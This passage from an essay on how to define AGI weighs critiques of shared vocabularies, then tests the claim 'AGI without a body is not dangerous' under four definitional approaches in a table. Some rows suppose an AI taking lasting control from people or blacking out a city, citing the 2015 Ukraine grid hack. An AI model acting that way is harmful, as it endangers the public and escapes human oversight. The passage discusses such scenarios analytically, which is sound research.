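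Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also do not accept that a shared vocabulary is neutral. *Levels of AGI* aims to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the same language would be best for all three. They compare it with the engineering scale for self-driving cars, which was supposed to be descriptive but, its critics argue, made automation look like the natural future of transport. By the same reasoning, a company that reports its models' perplexity every quarter may come to treat a lower score as a goal, even if it adopted the measure to slow down.

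The objection is right that if two people want AI to do different things, neither Hendrycks and colleagues' ten tests nor Morris and colleagues' grid will change their minds. But a stated definition at least exposes the conflict. If a writer specifies "non-physical tasks" instead of using "AGI" without explanation, the care worker can see that physical work has been left out and object to it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come close to making this point themselves, since they don't regard values in definitions as a flaw and want people to state them openly.

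The objection is also weaker for some terms than for others. Whether a model's log-perplexity is below 0.8 doesn't depend on anyone's values, although the choice of limit does. Altman and Brockman concede this when they write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Values then affect the limit rather than the definition, so people can vote on or negotiate the limit while agreeing about the measurements.

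### "AGI without a body is not dangerous"

Such a sentence could appear in almost any argument about AI and robots. Applying the elimination test to "AGI", "body" and "dangerous" gives a different claim under each approach.

| Approach | Rewritten sentence | What people could test |
|---|---|---|
| By effect | AI that controls no machinery will not cause a change as large as the industrial revolution that leaves most people worse off. | The whole claim only afterwards; before that, how many of the world's jobs such AI can do |
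| By dangerous properties | An AI that outdoes the best human strategists, makes plans and understands what power would bring it cannot take lasting control from people unless it has robots. | Whether such a system can get money, computers and human helpers in a controlled trial, and whether data centers can run without human labor |
| By threshold | A one-month AGI that starts with no access to robots cannot black out a city. | Whether it can do so on a replica of a power company's network |
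| By profile | Among agents with equal autonomy, goal complexity and generality, those in mediated environments kill fewer people per hour of use than those in physical ones. | Accident records, or trials of the same model in both settings |

Someone could consistently accept one of these sentences and reject another. The profile version may well be true, since cars and factory machines can kill people in ordinary use and office software rarely does. The threshold version is probably false. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the power companies' computers, and a system that beats most experts who have a month to work could presumably do something similar.

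The threshold can also be a perplexity score, as in "No model with a log-perplexity above 0.89 can black out a city without robots." This claim is just as easy to test, but Kaplan's figures suggest that the result would be of limited use. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same score, both above 0.89, yet o3 was far more capable. Finding that the claim holds for one model would therefore be weak evidence that it holds for the next.

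The Ukrainian case also shows a difficulty with "without a body" that none of the four approaches removes. The hackers had no robots, but once inside the network they could open circuit breakers, and a motorized breaker is an actuator. An AI that did the same would start without machinery and end up controlling some. The threshold version allows for this by specifying that the AI *starts* with no access to robots. The version by effect does not, so the two sides would have to settle whether a captured power grid counts as machinery the AI controls before agreeing on what would prove either wrong.
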